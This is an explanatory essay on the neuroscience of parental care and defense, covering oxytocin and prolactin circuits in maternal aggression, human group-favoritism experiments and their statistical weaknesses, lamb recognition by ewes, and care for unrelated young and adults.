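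Oxytocin affects maternal aggression, and experimenters have given it to people to test whether it also makes them favor their own group. The psychologist Carsten De Dreu and his colleagues described its effect in people as "tend and defend". The idea is that humans' loyalty to their group grew out of the defense of offspring. The evidence that oxytocin affects maternal aggression in mice is much stronger than the evidence that it makes people favor their own group.

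### Neurons that wake up in nursing mothers

In *Maternal aggression driven by the transient mobilisation of a dormant hormone-sensitive circuit*, Stagkourakis, Williams and colleagues (2025) studied the ventral premammillary nucleus, a small region toward the back of the hypothalamus. The neurons there that express the dopamine transporter gene also contribute to fights between males.

The team put an unfamiliar young female into the cages of 126 nursing mice on three consecutive days. Only 42% of the mothers attacked, although the team had chosen a kind of intruder that mothers attack readily. No virgin females attacked in the same test.

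In brain slices, the neurons from aggressive mothers were much more active than those from virgins or from mothers that hadn't attacked. Fighting itself could have changed the neurons, so the team also manipulated them. In eight mothers, silencing the neurons with light shortened attacks and delayed the next one. After the team killed these neurons in twelve mothers, those mothers attacked far less than twelve controls did.

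For the opposite test, the team used adult intruders, which nursing mothers usually sniff but seldom attack. When the light activated the neurons, mothers attacked within seconds. But the same stimulation only made virgins and non-aggressive mothers investigate the intruder more. Activating these neurons therefore causes attacks only if something else in the mother's brain has also changed.

Prolactin and oxytocin may activate these neurons. Nursing mothers had about ten times as much prolactin in their blood as virgins, and both hormones excited the neurons in brain slices from virgin mice. Oxytocin still had an effect when a drug blocked its receptor, so it may act partly through vasopressin receptors.

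However, infusing both hormones into this region on one side of the brain for 28 days did not make virgins attack intruders. Jamieson and Kohl write that the two hormones recruit these neurons during lactation, which goes a little beyond this evidence. Stagkourakis and colleagues did not block either hormone's effect on the neurons in nursing mothers, so it is unclear whether mothers need either effect to attack.

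### How aggression rises and falls with the presence of pups

A second pathway may explain why maternal aggression fades so quickly when pups are gone. It runs from neurons with estrogen receptor alpha in the posterior amygdala to neurons in the lower outer part of the ventromedial hypothalamus. Takashi Yamaguchi and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that the connections between the two groups strengthened during lactation and the hypothalamic neurons became easier to excite.

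The amygdala neurons also have many oxytocin receptors. According to HKUST(GZ)'s *Brain and Intelligence Seminar NO.42* (2026), a report on a talk by Yamaguchi, oxytocin strengthens the signals these neurons send. When the experimenters removed the pups, the mother's oxytocin fell, the signals weakened and she became less aggressive.

Yamaguchi proposes that the sex hormones of pregnancy first remodel the circuit, and that oxytocin then adjusts its output according to whether there are pups to protect. This model would also explain why the infusions of prolactin and oxytocin failed in virgins, since pregnancy hadn't remodeled their circuits. But the infusions were in a different region, so they test the model only indirectly.

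Liu (2024) identified one type of cell in the ventromedial hypothalamus of female mice that governs mating and another that regulates aggression. The aggression cells became more responsive to social cues as virgins became mothers.

Prolactin can also reduce maternal aggression. *Prolactin-mediated restraint of maternal aggression in lactation* (Georgescu, Aung and colleagues, 2022) examines its effect on the ventromedial hypothalamus. The University of Otago, where the team worked, reports that the cells active during protective behavior respond to prolactin and that the hormone limits the mothers' aggression.

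This seems to contradict the finding that prolactin excites neurons that promote attacks. A possible explanation is that prolactin has opposite effects in two regions, and a mother's behavior depends on the combined effect. Stagkourakis and colleagues point out that deleting the receptor from one region can't show prolactin's overall effect on the brain, but their own experiments can't show it either.

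Oxytocin's effect depends on the brain region too. Sabihi, Dong and colleagues (2014), in *Oxytocin in the medial prefrontal cortex regulates maternal care, maternal aggression*, blocked oxytocin receptors in the prelimbic cortex of new mothers. The mothers became more anxious and aggressive and cared for their pups less well. In this region, oxytocin seems to support care and restrain aggression. A nasal spray can't target one region, so these opposing effects make it hard to predict what oxytocin will do in a person.

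### Care without defense

The same hormones contribute to care and defense, but an animal can show one without the other. In *Inhibition of the medial amygdala disrupts escalated aggression in lactating female mice*, Abellán-Álvaro, Martínez-García and colleagues (2022) housed virgin females with mothers and their litters. The virgins readily cared for the pups. Over three days of tests with male intruders, the mothers became more aggressive, while the virgins never attacked.

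Defense can also interfere with care. Stagkourakis and colleagues activated the premammillary neurons in five nursing mothers while pups were scattered around the cage and no intruder was present. Control mothers retrieved every pup within a minute, but many of the stimulated mothers retrieved none in three minutes. They didn't attack the pups, so the neurons don't simply make a mother attack whatever is in front of her.

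It would make sense for a mother to stop nursing while she deals with an intruder. But the light may have activated the neurons more strongly than an intruder does, so the experiment doesn't prove that the neurons normally suppress care. *Wired for motherhood* argues that care and maternal aggression have distinct pathways that overlap in the lateral septum and in a zone that includes the MPOA and part of the BNST.

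Mothers can also protect their young without fighting, for example by carrying an exposed pup away from a threat. Jamieson and Kohl report that the prefrontal neurons connected to the MPOA are more active during this kind of defense than during ordinary care, and that disrupting them changes how a mother responds to the threat.

Oxytocin helps a mother overcome her own defensive reactions. *Freezing suppression by oxytocin in central amygdala allows alternate defensive behaviours* describes rat mothers that had learned to fear an odor. They froze at the odor when they were alone, but when their pups were present, they stayed in close contact with the pups or approached the source of the odor. Blocking oxytocin in the central amygdala made the mothers freeze even with their pups there. This is probably the closest animal parallel to "tend and defend", because one signal makes the mother protect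 her young instead of herself.

There is some evidence of maternal aggression in people. In their earlier review of prolactin, Georgescu and colleagues report that women who breastfeed are more aggressive after birth than women who use formula or have never had children. Jennifer Hahn-Holbrook and colleagues measured this in 2011 by letting women punish a rude opponent with blasts of noise. The women chose whether to breastfeed, so other differences between them could explain the result. In *Hormones Activate Aggression Neurons in Mouse Mothers* (AZoLifeSciences, 2025), Christian Broberger, who led the work on the premammillary neurons, says that nobody yet knows whether the mouse findings apply to humans.

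### Games that separate helping from harming

A person who favors their own group may want to help its members, to harm outsiders, or to protect the group from a threat. In 2010, De Dreu and colleagues published three experiments in *Science* designed to distinguish these motives. The participants, all men, sprayed either 24 international units of oxytocin, a standard dose in this research, or a placebo into their noses. Neither they nor the experimenters knew who had received which.

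The first experiment divided 49 men into groups of three and paired each group with a rival group. Each man received 10 euros and decided alone how to use them. He could keep each euro, put it in a pool that helped his group, or put it in a pool that helped his group and also took money from the rivals.

| Use of one euro | Effect on the giver | Effect on each of his two groupmates | Effect on each of three rivals |
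|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | +€1.00 | None | None |
| Pool that only helps | +€0.50 | +€0.50 | None |
| Pool that helps and harms | +€0.50 | +€0.50 | −€0.50 |

A selfish man should keep his money, because he gets back only 50 cents of each euro he gives away. The two pools benefit his group equally, so the only reason to prefer the second is to make the rivals worse off.

Among the men given oxytocin, 58% mainly used the pool that only helps their own group, compared with 20% of those given the placebo. The share that mainly used the harmful pool hardly differed (25% and 28%). The increase came from men who would otherwise have kept their money, since 17% mainly kept it with oxytocin and 52% with the placebo. Oxytocin therefore increased generosity toward the group but had no detectable effect on the wish to harm outsiders.

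In the third experiment, men chose whether to cooperate with a rival group in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side can gain by exploiting the other. The experimenters varied how much the rivals could hurt the man's group by refusing to cooperate, and how much his group could gain by exploiting them. Oxytocin made men less cooperative when the rivals could do a lot of damage, but it didn't make them more inclined to exploit rivals for gain.

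De Dreu and colleagues concluded that oxytocin promotes defensive but not offensive aggression. In their study, aggression meant declining to cooperate in a game played for money, which is very different from physically fighting an intruder.

A 2012 follow-up with 102 men tested whether they were defending themselves or their groupmates. When a man had little to lose but his groupmates had a lot to lose, oxytocin made him less willing to cooperate with the rival group. When he had a lot to lose, oxytocin made no difference. This result resembles parental defense more than the earlier ones do, because the men were protecting people more vulnerable than themselves. But the effect depended on a particular combination of conditions, so independent replication is especially important.

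Later work from the same research program suggests that oxytocin can support attack as well as defense. In 2019, Zhang, Gross, De Dreu and Ma reported a contest in which one group of three men attacked and another defended. The study had 480 participants, far more than the earlier experiments. Oxytocin helped the attackers coordinate and choose moments when the defenders were weak. In this game, at least, the hormone can evidently help a group take resources from others.

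### Names, associations and moral dilemmas

In *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011), De Dreu and colleagues tested Dutch men's attitudes toward real social groups. The men again took oxytocin or a placebo without knowing which.

One method was the implicit association test, in which a person sorts names and words as quickly as possible using the same two keys. If a man responds faster when Dutch names share a key with positive words than when German names do, he presumably associates the Dutch more strongly with good things. Other versions used Arab names instead of German ones. Oxytocin increased the bias toward the Dutch.

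A difference in speed between two groups could come from warmer feelings toward one or colder feelings toward the other. De Dreu and colleagues tried to separate these two causes and attributed the change mainly to favoring insiders. They also found weaker, less consistent evidence of some derogation of outsiders.

The results from the moral dilemmas are clearer. The men read about situations where they could sacrifice one person to save several. That person had a Dutch, German or Arab name, and the others were unnamed. With the placebo, the name made little difference. Oxytocin made the men less willing to sacrifice a person with a Dutch name, but no more willing to sacrifice one with a German or Arab name.

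The stronger of these results concern favoritism toward insiders. In their letter *Goodwill is not a fixed pie*, Chen, Kumsta and Heinrichs objected to treating this favoritism as evidence of hostility toward outsiders. But it can still harm them. If the men had to choose between sacrificing Dirk and sacrificing Helmut, greater concern for Dirk could lead them to sacrifice Helmut even if they didn't dislike him.

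### Chimpanzees before and during conflict

Liran Samuni and colleagues studied natural changes in oxytocin in two groups of wild chimpanzees in Taï National Park, Ivory Coast. Chimpanzees patrol the borders of their territory together and sometimes fight their neighbors, occasionally to the death. The researchers compared urine samples from these patrols and fights with samples from other activities.

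"Oxytocin reactivity during intergroup conflict in wild chimpanzees" (2017) reported that the chimpanzees' oxytocin was higher just before and during conflict with another group. Neither friendly contact within the group, such as grooming, nor the coordination needed to hunt monkeys explained the rise. Oxytocin was higher when the group was more cohesive during the conflict, but not when the rivals posed a greater threat.

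These results support a link between oxytocin and acting together against outsiders, and they avoid the problems of nasal spray studies. They fit the "defend" part less well, since a defensive response should be stronger when the threat is greater. Urine also reflects oxytocin in the body more directly than in the brain. And the rise could result from gathering for a patrol, so the study doesn't show that oxytocin made the chimpanzees more willing to fight.

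### When oxytocin increases generosity to outsiders

In 2017, Nina Marsh and colleagues reported that oxytocin can make people more generous to outsiders, which is evidence that it does not always strengthen favoritism. Their experiments in Germany had 183 participants, who could donate money to people in need. Half of the recipients were refugees and half were local people.

Participants with little hostility toward foreigners gave more to refugees than to locals even without oxytocin, and oxytocin increased this preference. Oxytocin alone did not make more hostile participants more generous to refugees, but their donations to refugees rose by 74% when they received oxytocin and also saw that their peers had donated generously.

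That increase depended on the peer norm, so it doesn't show that oxytocin alone reduces xenophobia. The participants may also have thought of the refugees mainly as vulnerable people rather than as a rival group. In De Dreu's games, the other group competed for the same money, whereas the refugees posed no such threat. The tend-and-defend hypothesis could be consistent with this difference, but it doesn't predict a preference for helping outsiders.

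A study in Israel is harder to explain in this way, because the two groups were in a violent conflict. Simone Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues reported in 2013 that oxytocin increased Jewish Israelis' empathy for Palestinians in pain. A hormone that only made people side with their own group should not have had this effect, although rating someone's pain isn't the same as giving up money or safety to help them.

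### How far to trust the nasal spray experiments

Most of the human evidence comes from small experiments. In 2016, Hasse Walum, Irwin Waldman and Larry Young estimated that such studies in healthy people had a typical sample of 49 and an average effect of 0.28 standard deviations. They calculated that a study of that size would detect an effect that large only about 16% of the time.

The arithmetic is fairly simple. If N people are split evenly between oxytocin and placebo, the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations, has a standard error of roughly

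standard error = √(4 / N)

With 49 people, the standard error is about 0.29. A result usually counts as statistically significant only if it is at least about twice the standard error, or 0.57 here. If the true effect is 0.28, a study this size can therefore reach significance only by overestimating the effect at least twofold. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 400 people.

Low power also makes a positive result less trustworthy. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas about oxytocin and 20 are true. With 16% power, they would detect about 3 of the 20. At the usual 5% threshold, about 4 of the 80 false ideas would also produce a significant result. More than half of the positive findings would be wrong, even if nobody did anything improper. The figure of 20 is an assumption, and the share of wrong findings would be smaller if more of the ideas were true.

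De Dreu's first experiment had 49 men, the typical sample size. It found a large effect, and the second experiment in the same paper gave similar results, which is somewhat reassuring. But a large effect in a small sample may be an overestimate. Studies by independent laboratories with several hundred participants would test the finding much better than more small studies.

Journals are also more likely to publish positive results. In 2016 Anthony Lane and colleagues combined all of their own laboratory's oxytocin studies, including the unpublished ones, and found an average effect that was not reliably different from zero. The studies with positive results had been much easier to publish, so someone who read only the published ones would have thought the laboratory had found strong effects. One laboratory can't represent the whole field, but few others have disclosed their unpublished studies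 in this way.

The best-known finding about oxytocin in people has also failed a rigorous test. Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported in 2005 that oxytocin made men more trusting. In their game, 45% of the 29 men given oxytocin handed the maximum amount to a stranger who might not return any of it, compared with 21% of the 29 men given a placebo. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including Ernst Fehr from the original team, repeated the experiment with 677 men after registering their methods and analysis in advance. They reported in 2020 that oxytocin had no overall effect on trust.

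This failure removes one of the main reasons to expect a small nasal dose of oxytocin to change how people treat each other. It doesn't refute the work on groups, because trusting a stranger is different from favoring a member of one's own group.

Researchers also don't know exactly how much of the dose reaches the brain. Gareth Leng and Mike Ludwig argued in 2016 that very little gets into the fluid around the brain, while oxytocin in the blood rises far above normal. Any effect on behavior might therefore begin elsewhere in the body. But Lee and colleagues sprayed chemically labeled oxytocin into the noses of rhesus macaques and reported in 2020 that some of it reached the brain. That makes a direct effect possible, but doesn't show that the usual human dose delivers enough to the right places.

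### Did group loyalty grow out of parental defense?

"Tend and defend" combines three claims: that oxytocin helps mothers protect their young, that it makes people protect their group, and that the second effect evolved from the first. Rodent studies provide good evidence for the first claim, although oxytocin reduces aggression when it acts in at least one part of the brain. The evidence for the second comes mainly from the small experiments described above.

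The third claim is the hardest to test. Mice defend their litters fiercely but show nothing like human loyalty to a nation or a team, so defense of offspring can't be sufficient for group loyalty. People would also have needed some way to extend their response from their own infants to unrelated adults, many of whom they have never met. Shared hormones are weak evidence that this happened, because evolution often reuses the same molecule for different purposes. Oxytocin, for example, also makes the uterus contract during labor.

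Jamieson and Kohl mention that in mice, some MPOA neurons that are active during parenting are also active when the mouse helps another adult. This supports the old idea that helping adults builds on parental care. But the overlap is partial, and it concerns helping an individual, not favoring a group or fighting for it.

Tend and defend would gain much more support if the neurons that mothers use to protect pups were also necessary for defending adult companions. It would lose support if these neurons played no role in group defense, or if oxytocin promoted unprovoked attacks as readily as defensive ones. The 2019 study of attacking groups is already some evidence for the latter.

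The human experiments are also poorly matched to the theory. Most of the participants were men, while the best animal evidence comes from nursing mothers after pregnancy has altered their brains. If Yamaguchi's two-step model is right, much of oxytocin's effect on aggression occurs only after those changes. Men might have a different mechanism for the same behavior, as mouse fathers do for care, but researchers would need to show this.

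### Oxytocin as a signal to pay attention

Shamay-Tsoory and Ahmad Abu-Akel proposed a different explanation in 2016. Under their social salience hypothesis, oxytocin makes social cues more noticeable and important, so its effect on behavior depends on the cues. In a contest between groups, the most obvious cue is group membership, so people favor their own group. If the cue is a generous peer or a person in pain, oxytocin can make people kinder to an outsider.

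This explains the donations to refugees better than tend and defend does. It also fits the finding that oxytocin makes the auditory cortex of mice more responsive to pup calls, and an earlier finding by Shamay-Tsoory's group that oxytocin can increase envy and gloating, which don't protect anyone.

Oxytocin can also lead animals to avoid each other. Brian Trainor told The Scientist that many people find this hard to grasp (*Mapping the Neural Circuit of Social Avoidance*). In a 2024 mouse study by Osakada and colleagues, losing a fight activated an oxytocin pathway that helped the loser learn to avoid the winner.

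The salience hypothesis can explain almost any result after the fact, which is its weakness. Researchers could attribute generosity under oxytocin to noticing a person in need, and hostility to noticing a rival. To test the hypothesis, they have to specify in advance which cue will matter and measure whether people pay more attention to it.

An experiment could test the two explanations against each other by having a member of a threatening rival group urgently need help. If salience is the main mechanism, oxytocin should increase help for the outsider when that need is made more prominent, whereas under tend and defend, people should keep protecting their own side. Both explanations could be partly right, since a parent has to notice a threat before responding to it. Salience currently explains more of the findings, but many of them come from small nasal spray studies and may not replicate.

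## Care for those who are not one's own offspring

Parents mostly feed and defend their own young, but many mammals also care for the young of others. A laboratory mouse will carry a stranger's pup to her nest, whereas a ewe that has bonded with her lamb will butt other hungry lambs away from her udder. Damage to the MPOA disrupts maternal care in both species, so something outside the MPOA must partly explain why ewes are so much choosier.

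### How a ewe learns one lamb

The smell of amniotic fluid, which covers a newborn lamb, repels ewes throughout pregnancy and strongly attracts them around birth. Keller and Lévy (2012) review this change in *The main but not the accessory olfactory system*. Ewes that have just given birth prefer a model lamb smeared with the fluid to a clean one. Washing the fluid off a real newborn often disrupts care, especially by inexperienced mothers.

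A ewe then has two to four hours to learn her lamb's odor, after which she rejects all other lambs, according to *Neurophysiological Mechanisms of Cow–Calf Bonding in Buffalo and Other Farm Animals*. She learns its appearance and voice more slowly. *The Effect of Environment and Husbandry Practices on Sheep Welfare* reports that she can identify it from a distance about 12 hours after birth.

Ewes can learn a lamb's odor without touching the lamb, so at least part of the odor must travel through the air. Chemists found 133 volatile compounds in the wool of one breed. Twins had very similar mixtures, which differed from those of other lambs. But when the chemists dressed strange lambs in jackets sprayed with a synthetic copy of a lamb's odor, that lamb's mother still rejected them, so the copy evidently lacked something that ewes use.

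The learning begins in the ewe's main olfactory bulb. During pregnancy, the bulb's output neurons responded to food odors but not to lamb odors. After birth, many more of them responded to lamb odors, and a few responded preferentially to the odor of the ewe's own lamb.

Noradrenaline, a signaling chemical linked to arousal, seems to enable a ewe to learn her lamb's odor. Its release in the olfactory bulb rises sharply around birth and frees the output neurons from inhibition, so the signals carrying the lamb's odor can grow stronger. Once the ewe has bonded, her own lamb's odor increases the release of both excitatory and inhibitory transmitters in the bulb, while a strange lamb's odor does not. Keller and Lévy suggest that the extra inhibition silences all the output neurons except those that process the familiar odor. Blocking the inhibition stops a ewe from recognizing a lamb whose odor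 she has already learned.

In several experiments, ewes did not restrict nursing to their own lambs but kept most of their maternal behavior. Damaging the noradrenaline supply to the olfactory bulb made ewes less likely to memorize their lamb's smell but did not disrupt their care. Ewes that received a local anesthetic in the medial or cortical amygdala during the first eight hours after birth let strange lambs suckle along with their own. Ewes that couldn't smell also nursed strange lambs, although the first-time mothers among them licked and bleated to their newborns less.

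A ewe therefore seems to have a general readiness to care for newborn lambs and a learned filter that excludes nearly all of them. Booth and Katz disagree with other researchers about which smell organ supplies the filter. They found that sealing the vomeronasal organ impaired selectivity, while treating the main smell organ with zinc sulfate did not. Keller and Lévy reply that Booth and Katz used too little zinc sulfate to abolish smell reliably (about 2 milliliters per nostril, compared with 50 in other studies).

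### Why mice and rats accept strangers' pups

A lamb stands within about half an hour of birth and can soon wander among other ewes. A ewe that fed every lamb that approached could lose much of her milk to her neighbors' young. Mouse pups can't walk away from the nest, so a pup in or near a mother's nest is probably hers or a relative's. A mother mouse can therefore protect her offspring fairly well by caring for whatever pups are there, without learning to recognize her own.

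*An accessory prefrontal cortex–thalamus circuit sculpts maternal behavior in virgin female mice* compared how quickly mice retrieved pups. On the first day, six biological mothers took 67 seconds on average and seven foster mothers took 57, but the difference was not significant. Ten virgin females took 402 seconds on the first day and only 73 by the third.

Virgins that live with a litter improve even faster. In *Wired for motherhood*, virgin mice were housed with pups from the pups' birth. In their first test, two days later, these virgins retrieved pups as quickly as mothers did. Virgins that met pups only in daily two-hour sessions needed at least two sessions to reach a similar level of care.

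Virgin females in the laboratory accept pups more readily than is typical of the species, since most wild females attack pups until they have a litter of their own.

### How virgin rats become caregivers

Virgin rats usually avoid pups at first, so they give the clearest evidence that an adult can come to care for young without pregnancy. Jacques Cosnier described induced maternal behavior in female rats in 1963, and in 1966 he and a colleague reported it in females without ovaries. *Aspects of nonhormonal maternal behavior in the rat* (1971), by Joseph Terkel and Jay Rosenblatt, lists both French reports.

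Rosenblatt's 1967 paper in *Science* made the effect widely known. He kept adult rats continuously with young pups and found that males, females without ovaries and females without a pituitary gland all began to care for the pups. Experimenters using this method replace the pups every day because virgins have no milk to feed them. The rats retrieve and lick the pups and even crouch over them in a nursing posture.

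Adult virgins typically need six to eight days but can take from two to 11. Younger animals can be much quicker. *Roadmap for maternal behavior research in domestic dogs* reports that 20-day-old females need one day and adult males need seven.

Exposure to pups doesn't always make virgin rats maternal. Pérez-Gozalbo and colleagues housed virgins with pups from the day the pups were born, and the virgins still weren't maternal eight or nine days later. Sensitization may have been less likely because these pups were growing older, whereas virgins in the earlier experiments received fresh young pups each day.

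The age of the pups also affects how virgin rats respond. Virgins tend to avoid or ignore pups between 2 and 10 days old, the ages used in most sensitization experiments, but they often kill and eat newborns. Rosenblatt's result therefore doesn't mean that any adult rat will come to care for any pup it is left with.

### What sensitization changes in the brain

Sensitization seems to weaken the adult's aversion to pups and strengthen its attraction to them. In 1974 Alison Fleming and Rosenblatt found that virgin rats became maternal much sooner if they couldn't smell, which suggests that pup odor had been delaying maternal behavior.

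Jamieson and Kohl report that sensitization in mice weakens two pathways linked to aversion. One is the connection from the BNST to the lateral habenula, which responds to distress calls. The other runs from the central amygdala to the locus coeruleus, the brain's main source of noradrenaline. A 2025 preprint, *Neural circuit plasticity transforms infant neglect into maternal care*, describes rapid changes in the central amygdala of female mice.

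Repeated exposure also increases activity in the MPOA, including its cells with oxytocin receptors, and in oxytocin neurons. In males, it increases activity in the nucleus accumbens as well. All of these also contribute to a mother's care, so experience seems to engage the ordinary parental circuit in a different way.

Sensitization is "nonhormonal", as biologists often call it, only in a limited sense. Rosenblatt showed that care can start without the ovaries or pituitary. Removing the pituitary eliminates the hormones it secretes, including prolactin, but leaves the hypothalamic neurons that release oxytocin inside the brain, so his result doesn't show that care can start without oxytocin.

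Male mice seem to depend on oxytocin more than females do. Miyamichi describes experiments where deleting the oxytocin gene from the paraventricular nucleus made males retrieve fewer pups and spend less time caring for them. Activating the oxytocin neurons there made virgin males care for pups that were not their own instead of killing them, but only if the neurons could make oxytocin. The stimulation also increased activity in the calcitonin-receptor neurons of the MPOA and reduced it in the urocortin-3 neurons that promote attack.

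The effects of sensitization can last for weeks to months after the pups have gone. Virgin mice can learn to care for pups partly by watching an experienced mother, so repeated contact with pups isn't the only way they learn.

### Juvenile mice start overnight

Mice can care for pups before they themselves are weaned. A 2025 preprint from Kohl's laboratory, *Overnight circuit remodelling drives juvenile alloparental care*, reports that the behavior appears abruptly between days 14 and 15 after birth. It doesn't depend on earlier social experience or, according to Jamieson and Kohl, on ovarian hormones.

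On the same day, the galanin neurons of the MPOA begin to respond specifically to pups. When the team silenced these neurons with a drug, the juveniles stopped caring for pups. Juveniles therefore need the same broad group of neurons as adults to provide care.

The team also traced the inputs to the galanin neurons, which came from a large, immature network on day 14. By day 15, many of these connections had disappeared. Microglia, the brain's immune cells, prune connections during development, and removing the microglia prevented both the rewiring and the onset of care.

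This is good evidence that microglia are necessary, but weaker evidence that pruning the inputs to galanin neurons starts the behavior. Microglia do many other things, and removing them could disturb development elsewhere. A more precise test would prevent the pruning only at the galanin neurons. Other laboratories also need to repeat the work.

Care by juvenile mice could benefit their own younger siblings, even though the circuit responds to pups in general. A female can conceive again soon after giving birth, so her next litter may arrive about three weeks later, while the previous one is still nearby.

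### Fathers as main caregivers, adoptive parents and grandmothers

Many people raise children they did not give birth to. In 2014 Eyal Abraham, Ruth Feldman and colleagues scanned the brains of 89 first-time parents in Israel while they watched videos of parents with infants, including videos of themselves with their own infants. Twenty were mothers who did most of the care, 21 were fathers who helped a mother, and 48 were gay fathers raising a baby with a male partner and without a mother.

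The mothers responded more strongly in the amygdala than the fathers who helped them. Those fathers responded more strongly in the superior temporal sulcus, a region at the side of the brain that helps people interpret what others are doing. The gay fathers had strong responses in both regions, and activity in the two regions was more closely linked. Among all the fathers, this link was stronger in those who spent more time on direct childcare.

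In each gay couple, only one man was the baby's biological father. Abraham and colleagues found no difference between biological and adoptive fathers, which suggests that neither pregnancy nor genetic relatedness is necessary for this pattern of activity. But the team scanned the men only after they had become fathers. Caring for a baby may have changed their brains, or men who already responded strongly may have chosen to do more of the care.

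In scans described by PsyPost, the brains of 32 first-time fathers in Los Angeles responded differently to silent clips of their own baby than to clips of an unfamiliar one, about eight months after the birth. But a father can learn which baby is his from months of contact, just as an adoptive parent can.

Johanna Bick, Mary Dozier and colleagues (2013) followed 41 foster mothers as they got to know a baby. In the first two months, mothers who produced more oxytocin had larger electrical brain responses to pictures of infants in general. Three months later, oxytocin was associated specifically with the mothers' responses to their own foster baby. At both times, mothers with more oxytocin showed more delight in the baby.

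These associations could mean that oxytocin helps a foster mother bond with one child, or that affectionate contact releases oxytocin. Marisela Hernández-González and colleagues (2016) also found similar but not identical electrical responses in biological and adoptive mothers watching videos of a baby smiling or crying. These recordings measure activity near the surface of the brain, so they can't show whether the MPOA is involved.

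Grandparents also commonly care for young that are not their own offspring. In a 2021 study, James Rilling and colleagues scanned the brains of 50 grandmothers and found that photographs of a grandchild activated areas linked to sharing emotions, while photographs of the grandchild's parent activated areas more associated with understanding another person's thoughts. Jamieson and Kohl note that grandmothers improve the survival of grandoffspring in killer whales and of calves in Asian elephants. Nobody has tested whether lasting changes in the parental circuit are responsible for grandmothers' care.

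### Dogs as objects of care

People also care for animals of other species. Luke Stoeckel and colleagues (2014) scanned 14 women who had a young child and had owned a dog for at least two years. Each woman looked at photographs of her own child and dog and of an unfamiliar child and dog.

In a study of 14 mothers, a woman's own child and her own dog both activated regions involved in emotion and reward, including the amygdala. Only the child activated a midbrain area that includes the VTA, while the dog produced a stronger response than the child in the fusiform gyrus, which processes faces. The overlap suggests that attachment to a pet uses some of the same brain regions as attachment to a child, but a loved house or car might activate reward regions too. The sample is also too small to establish that dogs don't activate the VTA.

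Miho Nagasawa and colleagues (2015) looked for a hormonal link between dogs and their owners. In one experiment, 30 owners spent half an hour with their dogs. Urinary oxytocin rose in both owner and dog if the dog had gazed at the owner a lot. Hand-raised wolves seldom gazed at their handlers, and neither the wolves nor the handlers showed this effect.

In a second experiment, the team sprayed oxytocin into dogs' noses. Female dogs then gazed longer at their owners, whose oxytocin rose although they had received no spray. Male dogs did not respond this way. Nagasawa and colleagues proposed that gaze and oxytocin reinforce each other in a loop, as they may between mother and infant, and that dogs acquired this ability during domestication.

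The evidence for a loop between gaze and oxytocin is weak. The group that gazed a lot had only eight dogs, and nobody predicted that the oxytocin spray would work only in females. Oxytocin in urine is also a poor measure of oxytocin in the brain. In a 2016 commentary, Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues questioned the interpretation of the results, and Sarah Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2019) did not find a reliable rise in oxytocin when dogs and owners interacted. The comparison with wolves is weak evidence about domestication, because wolves may avoid eye contact for other reasons and their life with people differed from the dogs'.

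Even if the loop is real, it concerns attention and affection more than care. A better test would measure whether an owner's response to a dog predicts how well the owner cares for it when it is ill and no longer returns the owner's gaze.

### Neurons for parenting and for comforting adults

The best evidence that the circuits for parental care are also used in caring for other adults comes from mice. Mice often groom a companion that has just been through something stressful. *Shared neural substrates of prosocial and parenting behaviors* (Fangmiao Sun, Weizhe Hong and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examines whether this comforting uses the same neurons as care for pups.

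Mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults, according to UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others*. General sociability did not explain the relationship. Recordings showed that some neurons in the medial preoptic area (MPOA) became active when a mouse met a stressed adult.

This left open whether parenting and comforting used the same cells or neighboring ones. To find out, the team silenced the MPOA neurons that had become active during contact with pups. The mice then comforted stressed adults less. The researchers used light to control the neurons, according to EARA, an organization that promotes understanding of animal research.

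The silencing test is stronger evidence of shared neurons than MPOA activity during both behaviors, because the experimenters silenced cells that had responded to pups and measured the effect on behavior toward adults. Because the test selects neurons by what activates them, it doesn't establish that they are the galanin neurons. In the recordings by Kohl and colleagues, galanin neurons responded little to adult mice, although those adults were not in distress. Calcitonin-receptor neurons are also plausible candidates, since both pups and adult companions activate them.

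Sun and colleagues also found that stimulating a pathway from the MPOA to the dopamine system increases both parenting and comforting, while inhibiting it reduces them. Each behavior released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. UCLA Health takes this to mean that helping is intrinsically rewarding. That is reasonable if "rewarding" means that dopamine makes the mouse more inclined to help, but the finding doesn't show whether the mouse wants its companion to feel better.

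Other findings make a selfish motive possible. Neuroscience News describes an experiment in which untrained mice tried to revive anesthetized companions. Their efforts sped the companions' recovery and lowered the helpers' own stress. A mouse might therefore groom a distressed companion to calm itself, much as a female might retrieve a pup to stop its calls.

The MPOA is also only part of the system. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, studied mice that groomed cagemates in pain and licked their injuries. The helpers first became stressed themselves. Neurons in the paraventricular nucleus released vasopressin onto cells in the central medial amygdala, and those cells activated the VTA, which is part of the dopamine system.

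A 2026 preprint, *An oxytocin-gated circuit from the hypothalamus silences olfactory tubercle neurons to drive prosocial grooming*, traces another pathway, this one involving oxytocin, in mice that groom anesthetized companions. Comforting an adult evidently uses several circuits, only some of which also serve parenting. Even within the MPOA, the circuits for the two behaviors overlap only partly.

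### Did altruism grow out of care for offspring?

Frans de Waal argued in 2008 that empathy probably began with parental care, because parents who responded to their offspring's distress left more surviving young. Once animals could be moved by their offspring's distress, the same mechanism could also make them respond to companions. De Waal added that an animal's immediate motive for helping need not be the benefit that caused the behavior to evolve.

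Stephanie Preston (2013) made the proposal more specific, comparing human rescue with a rodent retrieving pups. In her model, people feel the strongest urge to help someone who is helpless, distressed and in immediate need, such as a drowning child, provided they know how to help. The same brain system also contains an opposing tendency to avoid, so a bystander who is afraid or doesn't know what to do may hold back.

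Sarah Hrdy's *Mothers and Others* (2009) explains why humans might have come to care for those who are not their own offspring more than other apes do. She argued that our ancestors became cooperative breeders, with fathers, grandmothers and others helping to raise children. Infants who could engage these helpers were more likely to survive, and so were infants whose helpers responded readily. Judith Burkart and colleagues (2014) tested whether individuals of 15 primate species would provide food to their group without getting any themselves. The amount of infant care by helpers predicted the results better than brain size did. This supports Hrdy's argument, although with only 15 species it is hard to separate causes that tend to occur together.

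Kin selection, the theory that genes can spread by making their carriers help relatives such as offspring and siblings, is compatible with all three accounts. Sonne and Gash (2018), in *Psychopathy to Altruism*, note that animals may favor relatives because they spend a lot of time near them. A brain that treats time spent together as a sign of kinship will also care for close friends and adopted children.

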